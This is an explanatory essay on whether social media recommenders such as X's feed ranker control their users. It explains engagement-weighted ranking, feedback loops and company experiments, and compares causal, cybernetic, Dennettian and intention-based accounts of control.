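# Do recommender systems control their users, and does control require an agent?

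## How a social media feed is ranked and what the dispute is about

A social media feed is the list of posts that appears when someone opens an app such as Facebook, YouTube or X (formerly Twitter). These platforms hold far more posts than anyone could read, so software called a recommender selects some and puts them in order. The model inside it that scores the posts is called the ranker. Companies generally build recommenders to raise engagement, the user activity they can record, such as clicks, likes, replies, watch time and return visits. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One’s Own Reasons*, points out that these measures correlate with profit.

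Critics say that recommender systems control their users. Others reply that software has no aims, and that something without aims can influence people but cannot control them. Both sides make assumptions about what the software does and where in the process it responds to the user, so this section first explains how a feed is ranked.

### From a pool of posts to a feed

X is the best documented case because it has published large parts of its code since March 2023. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the September 2025 version of the code, working backwards from the finished timeline to the components that produce it.

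When a user opens For You, the default feed on X, the system first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. The rest come from strangers, and X finds them using models of users' interests and past interactions. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything older than 48 hours. For each remaining post, a neural network estimates the probability that the user will react in each of fifteen ways, such as liking, replying or reposting. The system combines these probabilities into one score, adjusts it, and runs further filters for spam or violence if X has switched them on. Finally, it orders the remaining posts and adds advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow.

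The combining step is a weighted sum:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

Each reaction has its own weight. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish these weights from the probabilities. The probabilities are forecasts that can be checked against the user's behaviour, while the weights are the company's judgment of how much each reaction is worth to it.

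Take two posts and only two reactions.

| | Like probability | Reply probability | Score if a like counts 1 and a reply 10 | Score if both count 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34 | 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07 |

If a reply is worth ten likes, post B ranks higher, scoring 0.34 to A's 0.20. If replies and likes count equally, A ranks higher, scoring 0.11 to B's 0.07, even though the posts, the user and the forecasts are the same. B ranks higher whenever a reply is worth more than three likes.

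X now weights a reply ten times as heavily as a like. In 2023 its published weights were 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like; by August 2026 the reply weight was 5 and the like weight was still 0.5. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 algorithm and ran it on posts about the 2024 US election, first with the 2023 weights and then with the 2026 ones. The two rankings correlated at 0.995. A new weight can reverse the order of two posts with close scores, as in the table, and still leave most of the ranking unchanged.

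When a ranking score adds its terms together, a high forecast for one reaction makes up for a low forecast for another at a fixed rate. Li and Gao call this engagement fungibility. It means a post likely to get quick likes and reposts can rank high even if hardly anyone is likely to reply. Among real posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of replies, reposts and quotes combined on posts linking to low-credibility sites, compared with 46.4% on posts linking to high-credibility sites. Based on a simulation, Li and Gao conclude that adding the terms gives low-credibility posts more exposure than a rule that required some predicted replies would.

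The weights multiply forecasts of how one viewer will respond to a post, not the number of likes or reports the post has already received. After X published its weights, a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes, because the weight on a report is -234 and the weight on a like is 0.5. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an undated blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code, explains the mistake. Reports are rare, so the predicted probability of a report is usually tiny. If the ranker puts it at 0.0001, the report term subtracts 0.0234 from the score, about as much as a like probability of 0.047 adds.

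According to the blog, the newer system predicts about sixty reactions. It also adjusts scores after the sum. An author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and later posts keep less, down to a minimum of 25%, so that one account cannot fill the screen. Posts from strangers keep 75%. The system then selects 50 posts to display 35, because checks after the ranking will remove a few.

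### Three loops

The description so far covers a single request. Three feedback loops connect each request to the next, and they run at different speeds and change different things.

The fastest feedback loop works within a session. The recommender records what the user does with the posts on the screen and uses that record when it next finds and scores candidate posts. The ranker itself does not change, only the description of the user that it receives. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X combines this recent history with a more lasting profile that the model has learned for each user. The response can lag a little because X stores a scored pool of candidates for three minutes, and a user who refreshes within that time may get posts from the same pool.

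The retraining loop is slower. The company logs what it showed and what people did, and engineers use those logs to update the ranker itself. The logs hold reactions only to posts that the recommender displayed, so its past output affects what it learns next. If it seldom shows a user poetry, the logs contain little evidence about whether that user likes poetry.

X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, described a feedback loop in the site's feed. 404 Media quotes him as saying that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait" (posts that provoke anger to draw reactions) and that the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more of it. Because angry replies count as replies, they raise the forecast for similar posts. The feed then shows more of those posts, which draw more angry replies. Bier did not specify in this remark whether the loop worked through users'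 recent histories or through retraining, but either would produce it.

The third loop consists of company experiments. A platform gives different versions of the recommender to different users and keeps the version that scores better on the measures it has chosen. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's settings can differ between experiment groups, and that an optional feature, off by default, adds random variation to the ranking weights for each user and day. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes another mechanism, which assigns each post-viewer pair to one of a hundred stable groups so that X can withhold a fixed share of posts and measure the effect. Its default setting is zero. These findings don't show which measures decide real experiments at X, or how often X runs them.

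Staff also change the ranker by hand. In the summer of 2026 X began to favour posts from mutual followers (people who follow each other). Social Media Today quotes Bier as saying that the team had noticed that data about mutual followers was missing and that reply sections had come to feel like a battleground among strangers. He later spoke of a "15x boost" to the reply predictor for friends' posts. By the blog's reading, the code adds a bonus of 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large rather than 15.

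### Forecasting a reaction and maximising a reward

Engineers can train a recommender in two quite different ways, and much of the later argument depends on which one a company uses.

In supervised learning, the model receives past cases with the right answers, such as whether a user liked a post she saw. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit those answers. It does not reward the model for what happens afterwards. If a post makes the user keener or angrier next month, that does not affect whether today's prediction is correct.

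In reinforcement learning the system takes actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more of it over time. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, describes a video recommender of this kind for a platform like YouTube, with watch time as the reward. It evaluates sequences of recommendations together with the user's likely responses, and it aims at the expected total

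r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward from the present recommendation, r₁ the reward from the next one, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a viewer usually watches a ten-minute documentary to the end and then closes the app. If she is shown the first six-minute episode of a series instead, she usually watches it and two more of the same length. A system that ranks by predicted minutes on the next video puts the documentary first, by 10 to 6. A reinforcement learner with γ at 0.9 scores the series at 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 = 16.26 minutes and puts the series first. It has learned to score a recommendation by what it leads the viewer to do later. This feature worries people such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that such a system can gain by making its users more predictable.

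The ranker that X has published is a forecaster. It estimates the chance of each reaction to each post, and the formula adds up the estimates. The August 2026 code also contains an optional reinforcement learning method, a multi-armed bandit, which X leaves off by default. It tries out little-seen posts while learning how often people like them.

Graff writes that platforms train their models "to maximise" time spent and engagement. This is a fair summary of the commercial purpose, but it combines two steps. In a pipeline like X's, training makes the forecasts more accurate, and the maximising happens afterwards, when the system ranks the highest-scoring posts first. Graff's wording is literally true of a recommender like the one Crook describes.

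### What companies have made public

When X first released its code in 2023, Elon Musk promised that outsiders would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". The September 2025 version fell well short of that. Bekavac and Mayer list thirteen missing pieces that the running code depends on, including the ranking model itself and the real values of 30 ranking weights, which were all set to zero in the public files. An outsider could see which reactions the system predicted but not which of them raised a post's ranking.

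In January 2026, X published a rewritten system with a ranker adapted from the design of Grok, the language model of Musk's company xAI. In May it added a version that outsiders could run from end to end (X, 2026). The largest step was the release of its working weights on 13 August. They count copying a post's link forty times as much as a like, as Antipov (2026) points out in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. X says that outside researchers had already trained and run the scoring system independently, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). The August release provides the numbers for the current system that Bekavac and Mayer found missing for the older one.

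Much of the system is still secret. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X is withholding the Grok systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules because, it says, spammers would use them to evade detection. Users' data are also private. Bekavac and Mayer add that outsiders cannot confirm that the code a company discloses is the code it runs. Readers can now look up the weight on a reply, but no release of code would explain why the ranker gives one post a reply probability of 0.03 and another 0.01, because that depends on parameters it learned from past behaviour. *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, from the Hamburg media research institute Leibniz-HBI, complains that preferences once legible in the source code are now contained in the trained model.

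Other companies have disclosed much less about their code. According to Graff, outsiders know about Facebook's ranking from leaked documents, employees' remarks and public statements, some made in response to US Senate hearings. The inputs include clicks, comments, cursor movements and reading time. In Meta's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said the company was merging large language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Research that moves ranking into such models will make it even harder to infer the result from the code. Engineering papers help explain methods, but they do not establish what a platform runs in 2026. Crook's account of the video recommender draws on two such papers, from 2019 and 2023.

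The EU's Digital Services Act goes further, requiring online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, and give vetted researchers the non-public data they need to study systemic risks. The act does not mention source code. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros for three breaches of the act, one of which concerned researchers' access to data.

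### The dispute

The argument that feeds control people starts with a feedback loop. Many times a day, a recommender records what a user does, changes what the user sees next and records the response, for a company that gains when the user stays. In a seven-week experiment on X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also found that switching from a chronological to an algorithmic feed raised engagement and moved users' political opinions (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*). Crook goes further and describes the recommender as a kind of adversary that people fail to recognise, because it pursues its objective effectively without a face, a body or any initiative of its own.

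Opponents of this argument accept nearly all of these facts but reject the conclusion. They define influence as any causal effect on what a person does or thinks, so even the weather influences people. Control, they argue, also requires an aim towards which the controller steers the person. They say a ranker has no aim because it only computes probabilities, which another line of code sorts. A critic can answer that control doesn't need an aim, or that training can give software something close enough to one.

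A person can doubt that the software has aims and still object to the platforms. Graff considers whether a manipulative intention could be attributed to the company, to individuals within it or to the algorithm, and finds problems with each option. He nevertheless holds that feeds wrongfully endanger people's autonomy.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "feed", which can refer to things of very different sizes. The controller could be just the ranker, a function that takes a user's profile and a post, returns forecasts, and does not change between updates. It could also be the ranker together with its retraining and the company's experiments. That larger system changes over weeks and months in response to what users do, and an experiment may favour a version because of effects on users that no one designed. Or the controller could be the company, whose staff have aims in the ordinary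 sense and can alter the weights by editing a configuration file. But a company can bring about a result that, as Graff observes, no individual in it intended.

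## What it means for one thing to control another

The ranker, the ranker together with its retraining, and the company all affect what users do. Whether any of them controls users depends on the meaning of control, which engineers and philosophers understand in at least four ways. On the causal account, A controls B if A makes a difference to B. On the regulation account, a system controls a variable if it senses that variable and acts to keep it near a target. A third account, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, ties control to what the controller wants and, in his later work, to feedback. On the intention account, control is something an agent exercises when carrying out a plan.

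Five cases show how the accounts differ: a thermostat that heats a room, a bullet, a guided missile, a person's past and a persuasive friend. The causal account counts all five as control because each makes a difference to something. The other accounts count only some of them.

### Why influence alone seems too little

On the causal account, A controls B if and only if B would have turned out differently had A been different. People use "control" in this sense when they say that the moon controls the tides. The condition is easy to test, since an experimenter can change A and watch B, but almost everything meets it.

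tsvibt (2022), writing on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, tried out several definitions close to this one. On these, control occurs when one element makes another do something, determines its behaviour, modifies its state or selects something by a criterion. None of them satisfied him. Words like "makes" and "determines" need definitions of their own, and if they mean only causation, they leave out part of what people mean. Someone who says that her desire for ice cream is controlling where she walks is explaining her route by where it leads. Some of the definitions are also too loose. If a person reads a message and revises her beliefs by a sensible rule, the message controls her. tsvibt allows that this might be right but finds it a little counterintuitive.

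A commenter replied that "control" already has a clear meaning, the one engineers use, and tested tsvibt's definitions against examples. Water that freezes in a crack can split a rock, but it does not control the rock. Workers who leave wet slate out in the frost to split into tiles do control the splitting, because they do whatever is needed to get the slate into the right form. An avalanche can determine what happens to a village in its path, but it does not control the village, because it would not change course to hit the village if the village lay a little to one side. For the commenter, control requires a variable, a way of sensing it, a target value, a range of possible actions, and a rule for choosing an action that brings the variable closer to the target.

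tsvibt accepted this as one notion of control but said that it did not answer his question, which was what determines the direction in which a mind pushes the world. If a mind is a control system, one still wants to know where its targets come from. The commenter answered that a mind's purposes are its targets and that higher control systems set the targets of lower ones, while conceding that the upper levels of this theory are speculative. They did not reach agreement. But tsvibt's objection concerns the origin of targets, and a person can know that a thermostat is holding a room at 20 degrees without knowing who turned the dial.

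### Regulation

The commenter's definition goes back to the 1940s. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued that a machine can behave purposefully if it works by negative feedback, meaning that the gap between its present state and its goal guides what it does next. A torpedo that homes in on a ship works this way. A snake striking at a frog may not, because the strike is too fast to correct once it has begun.

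The calculation for a thermostat is short. Household thermostats often just switch the heating on and off, so consider one that varies the heat in proportion to the error, the gap between the target and the actual temperature. The target is 20 degrees, and the baseline heating is just enough to hold it on an ordinary day. Then a cold spell arrives that would lower the room by 10 degrees if the heating stayed the same. The gain is the number of degrees of extra warming that the thermostat supplies for each degree of error. At the temperature where the room settles,

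error = disturbance − (gain × error)

and therefore

error = disturbance / (1 + gain)

With a gain of 9, the error is 10 / (1 + 9) = 1 degree, so the room settles at 19. One degree of error produces nine degrees of extra warming, which offsets all but one degree of the cold.

| Gain | Error after a 10-degree cold shock | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed heating) | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 |
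| 9 | 1 | 19 |
| 99 | 0.1 | 19.9 |

A higher gain leaves a smaller error, but heat takes time to spread through a real room, so too high a gain makes the temperature overshoot and swing back and forth. Some error always remains in this design because without it there would be no extra heat. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued more generally in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that a regulator that responds only to error cannot be perfect, since some error must occur before it can act. Many industrial controllers also respond to the accumulated error, which removes the lasting error but not the initial one.

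The heater's power sets another limit. If the heater can supply only 6 degrees of extra warming, the same cold spell leaves the room no warmer than 16, however high the gain. Ashby stated a more general limit, the law of requisite variety, by which a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. For example, if there are ten possible disturbances and each leads to a different outcome under the same response, a regulator with only two responses can narrow the outcomes to five at best.

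The calculation involves a temperature reading, a dial setting, a multiplication and a heater, but no beliefs or desires. The thermostat has only a reading below 20 degrees, with no model of the room or information about the weather. If a candle is placed under the sensor, the reading rises and the thermostat cuts the heating, so the room gets colder while the temperature at the sensor stays close to 20. The thermostat controls the temperature at its sensor, which is usually but not always the one its owner cares about.

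A thermostat's dial shows its target, but people and animals have no such display. The American engineer William Powers proposed a test for identifying what they control in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), where he argued that living things act to control what they perceive. The observer guesses at a variable, works out how far a disturbance would move it if nothing opposed the movement, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable moves about as far as predicted, the system is not controlling it. If it moves much less, the observer checks whether the system's own actions are opposing the disturbance, and whether the opposition stops when the system can no longer sense the variable.

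For the thermostat, the predicted fall is 10 degrees and the observed fall is 1. Their ratio is 1 plus the gain, so the observer could work out that the gain is 9 without looking inside the thermostat. The further checks are needed because thick stone walls also reduce the fall in temperature during a cold spell. Covering the sensor stops the thermostat from responding to the cold but doesn't change the effect of the walls.

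Powers demonstrated the test with two rubber bands knotted together. One person holds a free end and tries to keep the knot over a mark on the table, while another person holds the other end and moves it about. The knot hardly moves, and the first person's hand mirrors nearly every movement of the second's. An observer who looked only for strong cause and effect would conclude that the second person's hand controls the first's, and would miss that the first person is controlling the knot's position. But once the second person works out that the first is holding the knot over the mark, he can put her hand almost anywhere he likes by moving his own. Anyone who knows what a person is controlling and can disturb it can control that person.

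Biologists look for similar signs when they decide whether an organism is pursuing a goal. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) describes a dung beetle leaving a dung pile to escape competition from other beetles. The beetle is persistent, because it gets away even if obstacles force it back towards the pile for a while, and plastic, because it gets away wherever it starts. The thermostat is persistent and plastic too, because it brings the room back towards 20 after a door has stood open, whether the room starts at 12 or 17.

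### Dennett on wanting and feedback

Dennett defined control in *Elbow Room* (1984), his book on free will. As Gentry reports the definition from the 2015 edition in *Extended Control Systems* (2020), A controls B exactly when A can put B into any of its normal states that A wants. The definition requires only the ability to do this, so a driver can control a parked car without moving it. It also concerns a range of states, so if a lamp has low and high settings but the switch reaches only the high one, a person who wants low light to that extent does not control the lamp.

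Gentry says that Dennett does not mean the word "wants" to restrict control to people and animals, though it seems to, and suggests replacing wants with goal-states. With that change, a camera's autofocus counts as controlling the lens. It splits the incoming light into two images, compares them, computes how far the lens is from focus, sends the lens a correction and repeats the comparison until the images coincide. The photographer, in turn, controls the autofocus by switching it on.

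The 1984 definition does not mention feedback, but Dennett's later work makes it central. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019), a lecture at Amherst College, he argues that causation and control are different, using examples of remote control and ballistic trajectories. A shooter causes a bullet to fly and chooses its direction, but nobody can correct it once it has left the barrel, so it misses if the target steps aside or the wind picks up. A guided missile can be corrected in flight, either by an operator who watches its course or by its own sensors and fins. A drone pilot also depends on feedback loops, and Dennett allows that a drone may be under the control of no agent but itself.

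Something can count as control under one version of his account but not the other. A good marksman at an indoor range can put a hole in whichever ring of the target he wants, so on the 1984 wording he controls where the hole appears. But he cannot control the bullet in flight, because he cannot act on what he sees. Anyone who can predict the disturbances well enough can do without feedback, but people rarely can, which is why feedback matters so much in practice.

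Dennett used the distinction to defend free will. In a 2018 exchange in *Aeon* magazine, the philosopher Gregg Caruso argued that what people do ultimately results from factors beyond their control, so nobody truly deserves blame or praise. *Moral Responsibility* (2022), a blog post, quotes Dennett's answer that the past does not control people, because to do so it would have to "monitor feedback about your behaviour and adjust its interventions", which it cannot do. An adult's childhood helped make her what she is, but nothing in it changes in response if she now moves to another city or changes her mind about religion.

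Caruso compares everyone to Elizabeth, a woman in a thought experiment whom evil neuroscientists manipulate into murder through a brain implant. According to *Just Deserts*, a Philosophy Now review of his debate with Caruso, Dennett replies that controlling people is very difficult outside thought experiments, and that if anyone could do it routinely, nobody would have free will. Unlike the past, the neuroscientists are agents who can pick an outcome and work towards it.

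Dennett's reply works against the claim that the past controls people, but Caruso needs only the weaker claim that people do not control what made them who they are. Something can be outside a person's control without controlling her. *Moral Responsibility* similarly objects that nobody is the cause of himself, and treats the debate as largely semantic. The past also includes people who did have feedback at the time. A parent who watched a child closely and changed tactics whenever she disobeyed may well have controlled some of her behaviour then, though those actions cannot control her now.

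### Control as carrying out an intention

Philosophers of action usually begin from a different problem, which is that a person can get what she intends by luck. Shepherd, in *The Contours of Control*, describes Frankie, a hopeless baseball player who shuts his eyes, swings wildly and hits the home run he intended to hit. Frankie's intention caused the swing, and the swing caused the home run, but he did not control the result, because he would have failed if the ball had arrived an inch higher or slightly faster.

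Shepherd therefore defines the control an agent possesses by a success rate. To measure it, we hold the intention fixed, vary the circumstances across a large and well-chosen set of cases, and count how often the agent carries the intention out. In his example, Bill throws a dart at the bullseye in 100 such cases. He hits it 11 times, comes within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. His control is 0.11 over hitting the bullseye and 0.82 over landing within five inches. These numbers mean little unless we know which cases were used. A player who is accurate at his own pub may do much worse with unfamiliar darts at another, so Shepherd separates control in a constant setting from control in varied ones.

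To exercise control on a particular occasion, the agent has to meet three conditions:

- what she does matches the plan in her intention to some degree;
- a match that close is within her normal range across the set of cases;
- the causal route to the result is one that normally produces her successes.

The last condition excludes cases where someone gets the intended result by luck, through a route that would not usually work. For example, a philosopher intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator, and the intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes and knocks it over. Shepherd adds that differences due to noise do not affect the degree of control, so if two free throws leave a basketball player's hands in the same way and only one goes in, the player exercised equal control in both.

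These conditions don't require that an action can be corrected once it is under way. A professional darts player can't correct a dart after releasing it, any more than a marksman can correct a bullet, yet he exercises a high degree of control when he hits the bullseye. Shepherd's account therefore counts the marksman's shot as controlled, although nobody controls the bullet in flight. Both can be true because the shot includes the aiming, which happens before the bullet leaves the gun.

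Shepherd also allows for control in the service of goals other than intentions, but he still defines control in terms of an agent who tries to reach the goal. Gentry rewrites the conditions so that a machine whose goal comes from its designers can meet them. In support he cites Shepherd's remark that an agent's physical constitution may extend to her tools, but that remark is about people using tools and gives little reason to think a tool can exercise control by itself. Gentry's better argument is that a machine with feedback has the features that made Shepherd's conditions plausible, including repeated success in varied circumstances. For example, with a gain of 9, the thermostat keeps the room within a degree of its target for every cold shock up to 10 degrees, which is a better record than Bill's.

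### The five cases compared

| Case | Causal account | Regulation account | Dennett's account | Intention account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat and room temperature | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a target setting counts as a want | No, unless a goal from the designers is enough |
| Shooter and a bullet in flight | Yes | No | No | Not in flight, but a skilled shooter controls the shot |
| Homing missile and its course | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the missile counts as an agent | Not the missile, but perhaps the person who launched it |
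| A person's past and her present choices | Yes | No | No | No |
| Persuasive friend and your decision | Yes | Only if the friend tracks your response and adjusts | Only as far as the friend can get the decision he wants | To the degree that he reliably gets what he intends |

The friend is the hardest case. Suppose he wants you to come to the cinema. If he mentions the film only once, he has influenced you, but he is not regulating anything. If he watches your face, drops the argument that bored you and tries another, offers to pay and keeps going until you agree, he is acting to offset your reluctance, and your decision is the variable he is regulating. He could do all this with true statements and good reasons. So control in the regulation sense does not always wrong the person, and the table does not show which friend has behaved badly.

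Dennett's definition requires more of the friend. He may be able to persuade you to go to the cinema but not to lend him your car or to stay at home when you want to go out. If he can bring about only a few of the decisions he might want from you, he controls you only to a small extent. On Shepherd's measure, the friend's control depends on what he is trying to do. If he can talk you into going to the cinema in 70 of 100 varied cases, his control over that is 0.70, while his control over borrowing your car could be close to zero. Shepherd counts only successes that the friend's intention helps to cause, so evenings when you went but his efforts played no part don't count.

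People also resist control in a way that rooms do not. A contributor to *Closed Loop*, a periodical about Powers's theory, compares controlling a hammer with trying to control a daughter, son or wife. The hammer has no wants of its own, so its user can insist on exactly the movement he wants. A person is also a control system, so insisting on behaviour that the person does not want causes conflict.

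The thermostat gives a numerical example of such a conflict. If an air conditioner with a target of 14 degrees and a gain of 2 runs in the same room on an ordinary day, the room settles at 19 degrees, with the heater supplying 9 degrees of extra warming and the air conditioner 10 degrees of cooling. The air conditioner has lowered the temperature by one degree, but the heater is producing as much heat as it did in the cold spell. tsvibt uses a similar example to distinguish the force a device exerts from its effect on the outcome. Similarly, a friend who argues with someone whose mind is made up may put her to a lot of trouble but change very little.

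In what tsvibt calls cybernetic control, one thing sets the target that another, mostly weaker, thing pursues. Setting a thermostat's dial counts because the thermostat can't reject the target it is given, while a request to a free person doesn't, since the person can refuse.

### Does control require an agent?

If only agents can control things, and the software behind a feed is not an agent, then the software cannot control anyone. The first premise sounds like common sense, and it holds on the intention account because Shepherd defines control as something an agent does in the service of an intention or goal. The premise doesn't follow from the similar claim that opens Shepherd's article, that anything that cannot exercise control is not an agent. That claim makes control necessary for agency but leaves open whether things that aren't agents can also exercise control, just as "all swimmers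 can float" leaves open whether other things float.

On the regulation account, control does not require an agent, because a thermostat controls a room's temperature without being one. Someone could defend the requirement by calling the thermostat an agent, but then anything with a sensor, a target and a heater would also count as one, and opponents of the claim that software controls people could no longer assume that software is not an agent.

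Dennett's account leads to the same difficulty. In lectures in 2019 he described a controller as an agent of sorts, so on his view control does require an agent, but his standard for agency is low. Dennett (2018), in *Nijmegen Lectures October 2018*, credits bacteria, oak trees and ants with a simple form of autonomy, or self-control, which requires sensitivity to what matters to them but nothing like consciousness. He also lists robots as agents, along with animals and human beings. If agency requires so little, then it is true that control requires an agent, but this rules out few machines as controllers. A standard closer to a human mind would rule out nearly all of them, but Dennett gives no argument for the claim that control requires an agent in that stronger sense. Researchers have proposed formal tests of agency that might settle where to draw the line for software.

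Those who think control requires an agent can reply that machines control things only metaphorically, so a thermostat "controls" a room much as a laptop "sleeps". People governed, steered and commanded long before anyone built a thermostat, and engineers borrowed the vocabulary of human control to describe machines.

But the origin of a word doesn't determine whether its present use is figurative. Physicists took "current" from rivers, and an electric current is still literally a current. A laptop "sleeps" only metaphorically, because most of what is true of sleep is false of the laptop's state. Every part of the regulation account applies literally to the thermostat: a sensor measures the temperature, a setting fixes the target, and the heater's output depends on the gap between them. The claim that the thermostat controls the room can also be tested without considering minds. If it is true,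 a 10-degree cold shock will lower the room's temperature by only about 1 degree.

The objection has more force against talk of wants and beliefs. According to the London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark*, Dennett recommends treating a thing as a rational believer with goals whenever this helps to predict it, and he sometimes includes thermostats. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett sets a stricter test. He thinks explaining an animal's behaviour by what it wants and thinks is justified when it reveals a pattern that chemistry would miss. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers them all. A thermostat seems to fail this test, because one simple mechanism explains everything it does. So "the thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees" may well be a metaphor,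 even though "the thermostat controls the temperature" is not.

Gentry takes a position between the two. He argues that a goal and feedback together require signals that are about something, as an autofocus signal is about how the lens should move, and that these signals get their meaning from the designers who chose them for the job. The room settles at 19 degrees whether or not he is right about meaning, but he is right that the thermostat did not choose its own target. Ashby had noticed that a good regulator gives control to whoever sets its target. If the owner turns the dial from 20 to 22 on an ordinary day, a thermostat with a gain of 9 brings the room to 21.8. Both control the temperature, the owner by choosing the target and the thermostat by holding the room near it.

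## Whether the feed and its user form a control loop

Like a thermostat, a feed senses and adjusts. It senses what the user does and adjusts what she sees next. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, describe this exchange in the language of control theory, calling the software the controlling agent and the user the controlled agent. The software chooses an action, such as recommending a video. The user's response determines how successful that action was and gives the software information for choosing the next one.

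But the same events can also be described with the roles of user and recommender reversed. Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, started from research on how human operators supervise automated machinery, such as aircraft and oil refineries. They drew the loop once with the user as supervisor and once with the recommender as supervisor, and concluded that both drawings were adequate. In the first, the user watches the recommendations and clicks to correct them, while in the second, the recommender uses the clicks to adjust its recommendations and get more clicks. Savolainen (2023), in *Who is the algorithm?*, finds a similar split in the public debate, where algorithms appear either as an outside force that manipulates people or as a mirror of what people want.

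So the feed and its user form a loop, but that alone doesn't show which controls the other. That depends on what each one senses and which changes it acts to offset.

### The parts of the controller

| Part | Thermostat | Feed | Is it present in a feed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Thermometer | Logs of clicks, replies, watch time and return visits | Yes |
| Actuator | Heater | Order of posts, autoplay, notifications | Yes |
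| Controlled variable | Temperature at the sensor | Predicted or actual engagement | Disputed |
| Target | 20 degrees | No fixed level; more is better | Disputed |

The feed clearly has a sensor and an actuator, but the sensor records behaviour rather than satisfaction, so a post that keeps a user reading for ten minutes in disgust looks like a success.

The controlled variable is harder to identify. The ranker computes predicted engagement, and the system puts the highest-scoring posts first. Within a single request, this involves no feedback. In *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers*, Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues (2021) call an approach feedforward when a computer solves an optimisation problem from data it already has and then applies the answer. Ranking one screen of posts works this way. Feedback enters when the user's reactions, which are actual rather than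 predicted engagement, return through the logs and affect the next ranking.

Suppose a user gets tired of cat videos and stops clicking on them. The forecasts for cat videos fall, and gardening videos move to the top of her feed. If she likes gardening, her engagement recovers. The loop has offset a disturbance without comparing her engagement with a desired level. A sceptic can reply that the system is only updating its forecasts with new data, and that a feed differs from a thermostat because it makes no such comparison.

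### Control without a set point

Sceptics have a serious objection to calling the feed and its user a control loop. A regulator acts on error, the difference between a target and the current state. A thermostat, for example, stops adding heat once the room reaches its set point. A system that ranks for engagement has no target level of engagement, so it has no error to act on.

Engineers have built controllers without a set point for a century. Oliveira (2026), in *Extremum Seeking Control*, traces one such method, extremum seeking, to 1922, when the French engineer Maurice LeBlanc proposed it for electric railways. An extremum-seeking controller varies its own setting slightly, measures whether performance improves, and moves the setting in the direction that helped. It doesn't need a model of the system it controls. Oliveira compares it to a cook who adds a little salt, tastes the soup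 and decides whether to add more.

For example, suppose that the time a user spends on an app depends on the number of notifications she gets each day, n, according to

minutes = 40 − (n − 6)²

The system does not know this formula. It can only try a number and measure the result. In each round it tries one notification fewer and one more than its present setting and works out the slope, the change in minutes per extra notification. It then moves the setting by a quarter of the slope. (Fractions are averages over several days.)

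| Round | Setting | Minutes with one fewer | Minutes with one more | Slope | Next setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 24 | 36 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 33.75 | 39.75 | 3 | 5.25 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 36.94 | 39.94 | 1.5 | 5.63 |

The steps shrink as the setting approaches 6, where any change would reduce her time on the app. The system does have a target, a slope of zero, and reaches it without anyone specifying how many minutes she should spend. Hauswirth and colleagues list not needing outside set points among the main reasons for running an optimisation as a feedback loop. The method also doesn't need a mind. According to *Sea urchin sperm exploit extremum seeking control to find the egg* (2021), sperm cells use it, and it requires only the value of a signal, with no direct information about which way the signal increases.

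Extremum seeking is a counterexample to the claim that control requires a set point. But a feed is an extremum seeker only if it deliberately varies what it shows, and a ranker that always shows the posts with the highest forecasts doesn't. X's published code contains two features that would add some deliberate variation, a bandit and random changes to the weights, but both are off by default.

Company experiments, in which staff keep whichever version scores higher, fit the description much better. Burr and colleagues mention that Google used such an experiment to choose its link colour from 41 shades of blue. Here the controller includes the staff who decide what to vary and what to keep.

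Delay is another problem, because extremum seeking works when the controlled system settles quickly compared with the controller's adjustments. In a numerical example from Hauswirth and colleagues, a controller that moved too fast for the machine it was adjusting could end up at a different optimum or fail to settle. People can take months to react, so a company that uses a week of data to decide how many notifications to send may raise the number to a level that makes users turn them off the following month.

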